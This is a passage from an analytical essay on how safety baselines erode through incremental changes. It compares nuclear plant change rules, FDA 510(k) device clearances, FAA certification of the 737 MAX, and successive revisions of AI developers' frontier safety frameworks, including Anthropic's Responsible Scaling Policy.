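| 1 | 1.1 times | 10% |
| 5 | 1.6 times | 41% |
| 10 | 2.6 times | 65% |
| 20 | 6.7 times | 88% |

The dose never reaches the legal maximum, because each step is only a tenth of the remaining gap. The accident frequency rises by a tenth of its current value at each step, so the increases keep getting larger. Other requirements limit that growth. For example, a company still has to follow engineering codes, and it needs approval if a change would move an accident into a more frequent category, such as from "not expected" to "expected once in the plant's lifetime". But a category can be wide, and the Commission said that staying inside one did not prove that an increase was minimal.

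The dose rule does not entirely prevent slicing. In one of the Commission's examples, an accident with spent or fresh fuel would give a person at the plant's boundary a thyroid dose of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose), and a proposed change would raise this to 65 rem. The legal maximum is 300 rem, which is 275 rem above the current dose, and the company may raise the dose by up to 10% of that difference, or 27.5 rem, without approval. The proposed increase is 40 rem, so the company needs approval.

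Suppose the company instead makes two unrelated changes, each adding 20 rem. The first increase is within the allowance of 27.5 rem and brings the dose to 45 rem. The allowance for the second is 10% of 255 rem, or 25.5 rem, so it passes too. The dose is again 65 rem, but the company didn't need the Commission's approval. The industry's guidelines tell companies to evaluate linked changes together, which stops them from splitting one project to avoid review, but to evaluate unlinked changes separately. Companies can keep adding increases this way until the dose reaches 75 rem, a fixed ceiling that the Commission applies to this particular accident.

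### A baseline that moves for good reasons

The second change passes because the company measures it from the new dose, not the original one. The Commission chose this baseline deliberately. Discussing small reactors that do not have to update their safety reports, it said that companies must judge a change against "the existing facility", not the facility as described when it was first licensed.

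It makes sense to compare each change with an up-to-date description of the plant, because two changes compared with the same old description could both rely on the same spare capacity. The Commission gives the example of a plant whose safety report lists its emergency pumps as delivering 700 gallons of water a minute to the steam generators. Tests show that the pumps now deliver only 500. The company calculates that 500 is enough to keep the plant within its safety limits, so it keeps the old pumps and writes 500 in the report, without needing approval. Anyone planning a later change will start from 500 and cannot count on the missing 200 gallons. But the updated figure alone doesn't show that the plant used to have more spare capacity.

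This example might have had a different outcome under the old wording, which also required companies to get approval for a change that reduced the "margin of safety" behind certain operating requirements. The Commission and the industry had disagreed for years about what "margin of safety" meant, and the Commission did not think every margin was important enough to protect. It replaced that phrase with two more definite tests.

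First, a company needs approval if a change would exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material. This test makes no exception for minimal changes, or even for making a limit stricter. The pumps pass because 500 gallons a minute would not cause any such limit to be exceeded or altered. The rule therefore stops companies from changing the limits without approval but lets them use up the margin before reaching them.

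The other test covers the methods companies use to calculate safety. If a company assumes that its pipes absorb more of an earthquake's energy than it previously assumed, the calculated stress falls even though the pipes are unchanged. Under the 1999 rule, the company needs approval for this change unless it adopts a complete method that the Commission has already approved for that purpose. This part of the amendment probably tightened the rule. It also closed off one way a rule can loosen while its limits stay the same.

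The Commission's 1998 proposal would have required companies to describe the effect of each change on accident probabilities, consequences and margins when they updated their safety reports. This would have let the staff check whether several minimal increases added up to something unacceptable. Many commenters called the requirement burdensome and unnecessary, and complained that they would have to put numbers on increases they had judged only qualitatively. The Commission agreed and dropped it, though companies still send the Commission a summary of their changes at least every two years.

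The commenters had a point, since describing thousands of trivial changes in detail would waste time. But if nobody measures the increases in risk, nobody can add them up, which makes this sort of threshold hard to police. The remaining safeguard is the plant's risk model, which should capture many of these changes if the company keeps it up to date. Regulators could also re-examine the whole plant at fixed intervals, as those in many countries do every ten years.

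### Changes that interact

Specialists in other countries also worried about the total increase in risk. In 2003 a committee of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency set up a safety margins group with members from 15 countries. Some experts feared that several changes to a plant could have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, and could threaten the original safety margins even if the plant met every regulation.

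The group described how margins had been shrinking. Under economic pressure, companies had raised the power of existing plants, run their fuel for longer and extended the plants' lives. When the old, cautious calculations showed that a modified plant would break a limit, companies turned to more realistic ones that showed it would not. People often said that the new methods had "liberated" extra margin, but the group replied that the modified plant was closer to the limit. The group did not defend the old calculations as reliable, however, because nobody can prove that combining many cautious assumptions always gives a cautious result.

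It proposed including margins in the risk assessment. Analysts list all plausible chains of events, including those in which the safety systems work. For each one, they simulate the accident many times, varying the uncertain inputs, to find the chance that a quantity such as the fuel temperature exceeds its limit. They multiply this chance by how often the chain of events is expected to occur, then add up the results. Exceeding the limit counts as damage, which is a cautious simplification because actual failure occurs beyond the limit.

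The group illustrated this with an imaginary reactor whose owner wants to test an emergency cooling system less often and also reduce its capacity. The table shows the main accident involved. The group calculated the first and last rows, and the rows between them follow from its figures.

| | Accidents per million reactor-years | Chance that the core is damaged | Core damage per million reactor-years |
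|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Less testing only | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Lower capacity only | 50 | 75% | 37.5 |
| Both changes | 60 | 75% | 45 |

Judged separately, the changes add 5 and 12.5, or 17.5 in total. Together they add 20, about a seventh more, because the higher chance of damage also applies to the extra accidents. This difference grows with the size of the changes. If one change doubled the number of accidents and another doubled the chance of damage, each would add 25 alone and the two would add 75 together.

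### Why measured risk can fall while margins shrink

The group's method also addresses a weakness in ordinary risk assessments, which usually classify a whole chain of events as either safe or damaging. If the emergency pumps work and the fuel is predicted to stay below its temperature limit, the analysts count no core damage, whether the margin is 300 degrees or 10.

Suppose better maintenance halves the number of accidents in which a plant's pumps fail and the core is destroyed, from 20 to 10 per million reactor-years. Meanwhile, the company raises the plant's power. Accidents in which the pumps work are much more common, at 1,000 per million reactor-years, and the higher power raises the chance that one of them damages the core from 0.1% to 3%. An ordinary assessment would show the core damage frequency halving, from 20 to 10 per million reactor-years. A calculation that included the lost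 safety margin would show it rising from 21 to 40.

Real plants may not have followed this pattern, and better equipment could easily outweigh some loss of margin. But the example shows that a falling core damage frequency does not prove that a series of relaxations did no harm. One would also need to know whether the models could detect the kind of margin the relaxations used up.

The group tried its method on two real problems. The first was the risk that debris from a broken pipe would clog the screens in front of the emergency pumps. The group estimated the benefit of enlarging the screens from 125 to 1,100 square feet, but warned that the model was too simplified to support any conclusion about safety. The second was a proposed power increase at Kori 3, a South Korean reactor. The group found that the power increase had a negligible effect on the margin that the regulator controls, and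 used the case to show how it affected the margin available to the company.

Neither case tested the main fear, which was of several loosenings adopted together. The follow-up study, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margin Evaluation* (2011), came closer. It combined a proposed American rule that would change how companies analyse accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water with a 10% increase in power at the Zion plant in Illinois (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2021). Its main aim was to find out whether the method was practical.

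That doubt was reasonable, because the 2007 group had used only a limited set of accidents and expected a broader study to need many simulations and better software to manage them. The group also noted that the uncertainties tend to be larger for rare, severe accidents than for the ones engineers traditionally analyse. A regulator could use the method to compare two versions of a plant, but would have much less reason to trust it to show whether the worst accidents had become slightly more likely.

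## Medical devices and aircraft: judging each version against the last

A nuclear company that changes its plant measures the change from the plant as it now stands. Makers of medical devices and aircraft can use the same kind of moving baseline to win approval for a whole new product. The manufacturer picks a product that the regulator has already accepted, lists the differences, and supplies evidence about them. The regulator takes the rest as settled. Once approved, the new product can serve as the comparison for the next.

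Judging each version against the last saves a lot of work. If a product has 1,000 features and a new version changes 50, reviewers examine only those 50. But if every version changes a different 50, none of the original features remain after 20 versions, and no single review has covered more than 5% of the product. Problems can also arise much earlier if one of the 50 changed features works badly with one of the 950 unchanged ones.

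### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

In the United States, makers of the riskiest medical devices must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their products are safe and effective. Most other devices that need review go through the *510(k)* process, in which the maker only has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale, called the *predicate*. The new device must have the same purpose as the predicate and be as safe and effective. Its technology must also be the same, or differ only in ways that raise no new kinds of safety question.

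Congress set up this system in 1976, when thousands of devices were already on the market, and let makers of new devices claim equivalence to those, partly to avoid shielding established firms from competition. Many chains of equivalence therefore begin with a device that the FDA never assessed.

In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) found 95 different devices in the ancestry of the ASR, an implant in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. The ancestry branches because a maker can claim equivalence to several earlier devices or to parts of them. The ASR reached American surgeons in the mid-2000s, so a line of equivalence going back to 1976 covers about three decades. Ardaugh and colleagues point out that nobody had assessed many of these earlier devices for safety and effectiveness, and that doctors had stopped using some of them because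 of poor results.

Infection Control Today, a trade magazine, reported in 2013 that makers could still cite a recalled device as a predicate if its manufacturer had withdrawn it voluntarily, the FDA had not ordered it off the market, and no court had found it misbranded.

The ASR's maker recalled it in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. Australia's national register of joint replacements had shown an unusually high rate of repeat operations after nine months. Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, write that the device "was never shown to be safe and effective".

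Comparing the ASR with its earliest predecessor, instead of its latest, would not have solved this, because the hip implant's chain of predecessors had no tested starting point. In the invented treaty, measuring from the original text would have exposed the danger because the original limit was sound. The implant itself needed testing, and Redberg argued in an interview with her university, UCSF (2013), that even the stricter approval route does not always require a randomised trial.

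A trial might still have missed the problem. Suppose 1% of ordinary hips and 2% of a new model need another operation within a year. In a trial with 200 patients in each group, there would be about two repeat operations with the ordinary hips and four with the new model, a difference that could easily be chance. In a register with 5,000 of each, there would be about 50 and 100. Trials protect patients before a device goes on sale, but registers are better at finding modest differences. In 2016 the FDA closed the 510(k) route to metal-on-metal total hips and required full approval.

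### Do devices inherit trouble?

The hip implant is a single case, selected because it failed. Kushal Kadakia and colleagues studied a wider range of devices in *JAMA* in 2023 and found that those whose predicates had undergone the most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to undergo such a recall themselves. This does not prove that the devices inherited defects from their predicates, because some kinds of device are more dangerous than others. A recalled ventilator, for example, is likely to have had a recalled ventilator as its predicate. Either way, a recalled predicate is a good reason for reviewers to look harder.

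The age of a predicate is harder to interpret. The FDA said in 2018 that nearly a fifth of the devices it was clearing by comparison relied on predicates more than ten years old, and it considered publishing a list of those devices to encourage makers to choose newer predicates. A newer predicate usually reflects better technology. But if every maker chose last year's model, the chain of comparisons would have more and shorter steps, the pattern in which gradual change is hardest to notice.

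Most chains end without a known disaster. Ralph Hall, a law professor who studied recalls from 2005 to 2009, found that more than 99.5% of 510(k) submissions had led to no recall of the most serious class. Recall figures include only harm that somebody noticed and traced to the device, and some implants take years to fail. Still, requiring a clinical trial for every new catheter or thermometer would delay many useful products to catch a few bad ones.

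### Changing a device that is already on sale

Makers also alter devices after the FDA has cleared them. They need a new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and they usually make that judgement themselves. In 2017 guidance, the FDA told them to compare the altered device with the most recently cleared version and to consider all the changes since then together.

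Suppose the FDA clears a pump whose alarm sounds ten seconds after a fault, and four software updates each add two seconds to the delay. The maker must judge the fourth update as an increase from 10 seconds to 18, not from 16 to 18. This prevents the maker from splitting a large change into small ones between clearances. But if the FDA then clears the 18-second alarm, later changes are measured from 18 seconds.

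AI software may need frequent retraining, so repeated submissions would be especially slow. Since December 2022, US law has let makers submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. In its final guidance for AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, the FDA also asks makers to assess the combined effect of all the planned changes.

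By law, another company that wants to use such a device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. Authorised updates therefore do not move the baseline for competitors. The FDA can still clear an updated version separately, and that version could then become a predicate.

### The 737 and the Changed Product Rule

An aircraft's *type certificate* is the regulator's approval of its design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. In 2012 Boeing applied to certify the fourth generation, the 737 MAX, as an amendment to that certificate, and the FAA approved the amendment in March 2017.

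Under the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a company needs a new certificate if a change is so extensive that it calls for "a substantially complete investigation" of the aircraft's compliance. Every part must then meet current standards. Smaller changes fall under the Changed Product Rule. According to the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force on the date of application. However, the company may use older standards if the FAA finds the change not significant, for areas the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the newer standard would be impractical or would not materially improve safety.

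The FAA adopted the rule because of gradual change. Its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) describes a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes. When deciding whether a change is significant, the agency must also consider "all previous relevant design changes". The FAA's since-replaced guide, *AC 21.101-1* (2003), counted those changes from the last time the product had met the latest regulations.

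The device rules lack this feature. An aircraft's count restarts only after the aircraft, or the affected part of it, has met current standards, whereas a device's count restarts after another comparison. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), written by an industry-led committee, gives an example. A manufacturer lengthens an aeroplane and raises its maximum weight by 9%, then replaces the cockpit displays, then raises the weight by another 10%. If the structure has never met newer standards, the FAA should judge the last step as a 19% increase. A 10% weight increase has traditionally marked the border of a significant change, so each increase could have passed on its own.

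The 2000 text made applicants show that the "changed product" met the standards, and a 2012 amendment narrowed this wording to the change and the areas affected by it. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) states that the agency had always intended and applied the rule this way. If so, the amendment loosened nothing in practice, but it removed words that somebody could have used to demand a review of the whole aircraft.

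### The sensor that had not changed

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions.

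The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), they found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. They judged that the rule dealt well with discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, how systems work together, or the limits of pilots.

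Boeing had not changed the sensor since the previous generation of 737, and MCAS did not affect it, so it fell outside the review of changes and affected areas. But the sensor did affect MCAS. A false reading could make MCAS force the new aeroplane's nose down repeatedly, which could not happen on the older one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that reviewers also examine "areas affecting a change".

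The experts traced other weaknesses to the same piecemeal approach. Boeing presented each change separately, with its own evidence, and mostly analysed failures system by system. For MCAS, it reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking closely enough that they still held. The cockpit's warning system met only parts of the current standard for alerting crews. Some of the 737's basic electronic architecture dated from the 1960s, but the FAA had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support modern safety improvements.

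The experts also thought the rule was meant to be stricter, with reviewers assuming that a change affected the whole aircraft until the company showed otherwise. This is hard to reconcile with the FAA's explanation of its 2012 amendment, which may be why the Joint Authorities Technical Review heard FAA officials interpret the rule in different ways.

### Faults that had other causes

Some of the worst failures could have happened on an entirely new aeroplane. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then gave it much more power so that it would also work at low speed. The company did not consistently update its safety assessments, and nobody identified what the redesign could demand of pilots. Here too, each version was judged against the last, but this happened on a small scale within one project, and the age of the type certificate did not cause it.

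Other failures left the FAA and pilots without information about MCAS. Boeing had references to the software removed from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that set pilot training was not fully aware of it. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS activating by mistake and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, so a reviewer who compared the MAX with every earlier 737 would still not have known about it.

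The FAA had also delegated most of the checking to Boeing's staff. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found too few experienced FAA specialists on the project and signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the agency. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which is responsible for aviation, stressed these failings in the committee's *Cantwell to Chao*.

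Both kinds of fault affected pilot training. Airlines prefer a new version that their pilots can fly with little new instruction, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions. Approval by comparison doesn't cause concealment, but it rewards a company for making a new product look like the old one, so the people best able to spot an important difference may have the most to lose by reporting it.

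### The case for reusing old designs

A long record of safe use is evidence that a part is reliable. If a part has flown for 100 million hours without a certain failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure happens less than about three times in 100 million hours. If its replacement has been tested for 3,000 hours without that failure, they can say only that the rate is below about one in a thousand hours. The new part may well be better, but there is less evidence for its safety. Regulators who force companies to start afresh would therefore sometimes replace a part known to have a small risk with one whose risk is unknown.

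In 2019, the US Department of Transportation asked a separate committee to examine the process. The Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020) concluded that derivatives are not inherently less safe than new designs, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*. AIN's *Expert Panel Endorses Max Cert Process, Calls for Upgrades* (2020) reports that the experts the committee consulted all said a new certificate would not have brought more rigorous scrutiny of the MAX.

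This answer seems too confident. A new certificate would have brought the unchanged sensor and the whole alerting system under current standards, which the amended certificate did not. Nobody can say whether reviewers would then have seen the danger. The general defence is stronger, since airliners, many of them derivatives, had only about one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. But a part's record only covers the job it has been doing. The sensor had a long history on earlier 737s, but it had never been used there to trigger software that could push the nose down.

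### Reform since the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which ordered the FAA to reconsider how it amends type certificates and to assess whether it evaluates changes from the perspective of the whole aircraft. The act also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying any new airliner without an alerting system that ranks warnings and helps pilots decide what to deal with first.

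Two further versions of the MAX missed that deadline. Boeing argued that pilots who moved between versions would be safer with the same alerts on all of them. In December 2022 Congress exempted both versions, on condition that Boeing add other safety features across the MAX fleet. The argument had some merit, but it also shows why a new standard is hard to apply to a family of products, since each existing version is a reason to make the next one the same.

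Congress had also asked about a time limit on amending old certificates. The research organisation MITRE advised against this and proposed a cheaper approach, in which the FAA would identify the most safety-critical standards and leave companies less room to negotiate over them. A group of six aviation authorities agreed in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022). The group also wanted a fixed baseline for deciding whether a changed aircraft needs a new certificate. The FAA would compare the aircraft with the design that first received the certificate, or with a later one only if that whole aircraft had met all current standards without exceptions.

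The 2024 FAA committee acknowledged that the older rule had been meant to work roughly this way, although the FAA and companies had generally compared each aircraft with the version it modified. It still disliked the change, fearing that manufacturers would put off improvements, including safety improvements, if each one might trigger full certification. It asked for a five-year transition and for permission to enlarge designs already past the limit by up to another 10% in each dimension.

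In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), the committee moved closer to the regulators' position, accepting that a later version could become the baseline only if the whole aircraft met a single, consistent edition of the standards. But it also asked the FAA to stop counting revisions of the standards when deciding whether a change is significant. At present, the more the standards have been revised, the stronger the case for making a company meet the current ones. The proposal would remove that pressure and probably loosen the rule.

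None of this was binding as of August 2026. The passage on earlier design changes had not changed since before the crashes, and the only amendment to the Changed Product Rule since the crashes concerned fuel efficiency. The FAA updated its separate standard for assessing system failures in 2024, but in one of the committee's worked examples, a manufacturer still applies the previous version to systems it has only adapted. In June 2026 the FAA proposed wider changes to airliner standards, which it called deregulatory and expected to cut costs without reducing safety.

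The effect of a fixed baseline would also depend on what the FAA measured against it. The 2024 committee proposed five tests, and an airliner that met at least three would need a new certificate. The committee's examples include three unnamed aircraft that appear to be successive generations of the 737, each compared with the original.

| | Fuselage length | Wing area | Engine thrust | Maximum weight | Tests met |
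|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second generation | +17% | +9% | +58% | +26% | 1 |
| Third generation | +17% | +37% | +47% | +40% | 2 |
| Fourth generation (MAX) | +41% | +40% | +109% | +66% | 2 |

The last aircraft has more than twice the thrust of the first, but it would not need a new certificate. The committee noted its "new flight control functions" but did not count them towards the test for aircraft systems because the underlying architecture was the same. Software like MCAS could therefore pass again, even if every change since 1967 were added up.

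## AI developers' safety frameworks: what successive revisions changed

Boeing had to convince the FAA that a changed 737 could be approved under the old certificate. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, write their own safety rules and can amend them without comparable outside approval. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Under a typical clause, if a model could significantly help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, the company will release it only with filters that block such requests and with stronger protection against theft.

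Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, most of them after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic can change its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) without a regulator's agreement. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company.

Frameworks avoid the selection problem that affects accident histories, because anyone can list every published amendment, including those after which nothing went wrong.

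### Counting the amendments

For *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published to explain its revisions. Seven of the developers had revised their frameworks. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment.

Zhu defined a commitment as any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may". Zhu looked for the counterpart of each old commitment in the new text and judged a difference material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Changing "will" to "may" was material, for example, but renumbering a section was not. When a commitment became stricter in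 one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

The comparison produced 710 entries, 173 of them new commitments. Developers materially changed 306 of the roughly 540 earlier commitments, and in 230 of those cases (75%) they weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the framework. Excluding mixed cases lowers the share to 70%.

The 75% figure excludes additions. If every new commitment were a tightening, loosenings would make up 230 of 479 material changes, or 48%. That assumption is probably too generous, since a new sentence containing "may" adds little protection. Nearly half of the additions come from two revisions, by Meta and Anthropic. A count gives the same weight to dropping a promise to stop training as to holding a meeting less often. Zhu also compares each version only with the one before, so a commitment that one revision weakens and the next restores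 appears as two changes, and the totals don't show how far any framework has moved from its first version.

### What developers told their readers

Zhu mainly asked whether people who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn what had changed. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes. On the strict reading, a change counts as identified only if the account makes clear which way the commitment moved. On the lenient reading, the account only has to mention the kind of commitment involved.

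| | Unidentified, strict reading | Unidentified, lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| All material changes | 64% | 30% |
| Commitments weakened, removed or moved | 70% | 33% |
| Commitments strengthened | 52% | 30% |

Microsoft's framework used to promise a discussion of possible improvements every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve. Microsoft describes this change in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so readers learn that the timing changed, but not that the discussions can now happen half as often.

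Developers described loosenings more vaguely than tightenings but were hardly more likely to omit them, since the gap almost disappears on the lenient reading. By Zhu's statistical test, a gap as large as the strict one would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the test treats every change as independent, and changes made in the same revision are not. The pattern also holds in seven of the eight revisions, which is more reassuring, although the margin is tiny in some.

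Vaughan used structural secrecy to explain what NASA's senior managers missed. It would also explain omissions from changelogs, but not why their writers describe loosenings less clearly than tightenings. Zhu thinks this pattern fits organisations that display their formal rules to outsiders while quietly relaxing them, but does not infer intent, because the people who write changelogs may simply be proud of what they have added.

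A serious weakness of the study is that no second person coded anything independently. Zhu, the sole author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first pass, and additional Claude models did all the checking. Claude was also judging its own developer's policy. It was not obviously lenient, since the two Anthropic revisions in the count had weakening shares of 82% and 93%, among the highest.

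The models agreed closely on which commitments had weakened, but much less on whether a developer's account had identified a change. On that second question, two of them fell below the usual minimum agreement for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient figure fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict one fell only from 67% to 64%. The 75% therefore looks fairly reliable, the 64% is a rough estimate, and the 30% could easily change again.

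In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. They found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They also pointed out that without changelogs and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a sensible adaptation or a retreat.

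Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it is willing to accept. If a developer commits only to keeping risk "acceptable", its framework has no fixed benchmark like the nuclear regulators' guideline for core damage.

### Anthropic's policy from 1.0 to 3.4

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, more than any other developer. The first, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

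| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of three; interim measures may stand in for late safeguards | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders in general | |
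| 3.0, February 2026 | Commitment to pause depends on competitors | Regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI research threshold requires a doubling of progress, not of researchers' productivity | |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | Oversight trust may demand outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons threshold redefined, in a direction the changelog does not state | |
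| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold not met if overall progress is steady; fewer staff see unredacted risk reports | Company must disclose that it has redacted a public report |

The company narrowed its promise to pause before dropping it. In version 1.0, it promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to scale up exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. In version 2.0, it instead promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not install the required safeguards at once, and it let two executives approve temporary substitutes that gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog, where the company said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Up to version 2.2, the company still promised to pause training a model if the model's capabilities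 called for stronger security than the company had.

Some of the early amendments followed breaches. On its web page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety buffer the policy required. Version 2.0 extended the deadline to six months and replaced the numerical buffer with a general requirement. The company said that frequent deadlines had forced its teams to rush, and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer. Both reasons are plausible. In the invented treaty, the hospitals also had a good reason, and the delegates also changed the rule that people were breaking.

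### The end of the unilateral pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was a complete rewrite. It separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moved the strongest safeguards into the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for the highest levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve, since RAND had judged the top standard of security against theft "currently not possible". The company said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

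Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Its narrower pause commitment now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has to match them.

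In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, expects some readers to be upset by the revision. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, people had mistaken a statement of intent for a binding promise.

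That is a fair reading of the text, but it doesn't answer the main objection, that the new promises leave out some situations. Suppose four developers are equally advanced and none can show that its models are safe. If all four had adopted Anthropic's new commitments, none would have to stop, because none has a clear lead or careful competitors to match, although this is when a pause would be most valuable. The original promise covered this case. Defenders of the revision can reply that if one company alone had kept such a promise, three developers would still have been racing, which might be no safer. Whether they are right depends on how closely the others follow, and the policy says that the feared situation "has not yet arisen".

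Version 3.0 is only partly an example of loosening by small steps, because Anthropic announced and explained the change, but smaller changes came with it. Of the 86 material changes Zhu counted, Anthropic's long explanation did not identify 58 on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. The company dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and moved its security-audit commitments into a separate compliance document without mentioning this. Anthropic has published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for five of its eight revisions, but not for this one.

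### Redefining the trigger

The rewrite also made the definition of "highly capable" models much more important. The two remaining promises to delay apply only to these models, as does the requirement for outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. A model counts as highly capable once it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic revised that threshold twice in the next five months.

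Version 3.0 described AI that would compress two years of progress into one. Readers noted that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Version 3.1 specified the first meaning, and the company called the change a clarification. The first meaning sets a threshold that is harder to reach, because doubling the research effort does not necessarily double the pace of progress.

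Version 3.4 addressed the possibility that AI tools speed up research while other sources of progress slow down. Suppose capabilities improved by 10 points a year before AI contributed much, and would now improve by only 4 without it. If AI tools bring the rate back to 10, progress is two and a half times as fast as it would be without them, but the threshold is not met because the overall rate hasn't risen. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, and that the threshold was meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

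Each amendment makes sense on its own, but both made the trigger harder to reach when the company's models were approaching it. Two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a new model had crossed the previous version of the threshold.

The threshold, as worded in July, went unmet for a few months at most. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought that the company had crossed it, judging by the July text, which was still the latest version in November. On 10 November Anthropic told investors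 that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what the company had observed in current models. A company trying to avoid the threshold would probably have waited for firmer evidence.

Then, at the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls the company's recent measures voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. The pause was stricter than the company's written rules seemed to require. But the company can end a voluntary pause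 whenever it wants, whereas version 1.0 set out in advance when a pause would begin and what would end it.

### Competitors as a baseline

OpenAI tied its safeguards to its rivals' conduct ten months before Anthropic did. Its Preparedness Framework began as a trial version in December 2023. The second version, published in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, a change noted in the changelog. The least careful competitor can therefore lower the baseline for OpenAI's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several developers measure their risk against each other's, standards could weaken across the group. Each developer could then truthfully say it had added little to the existing risk.

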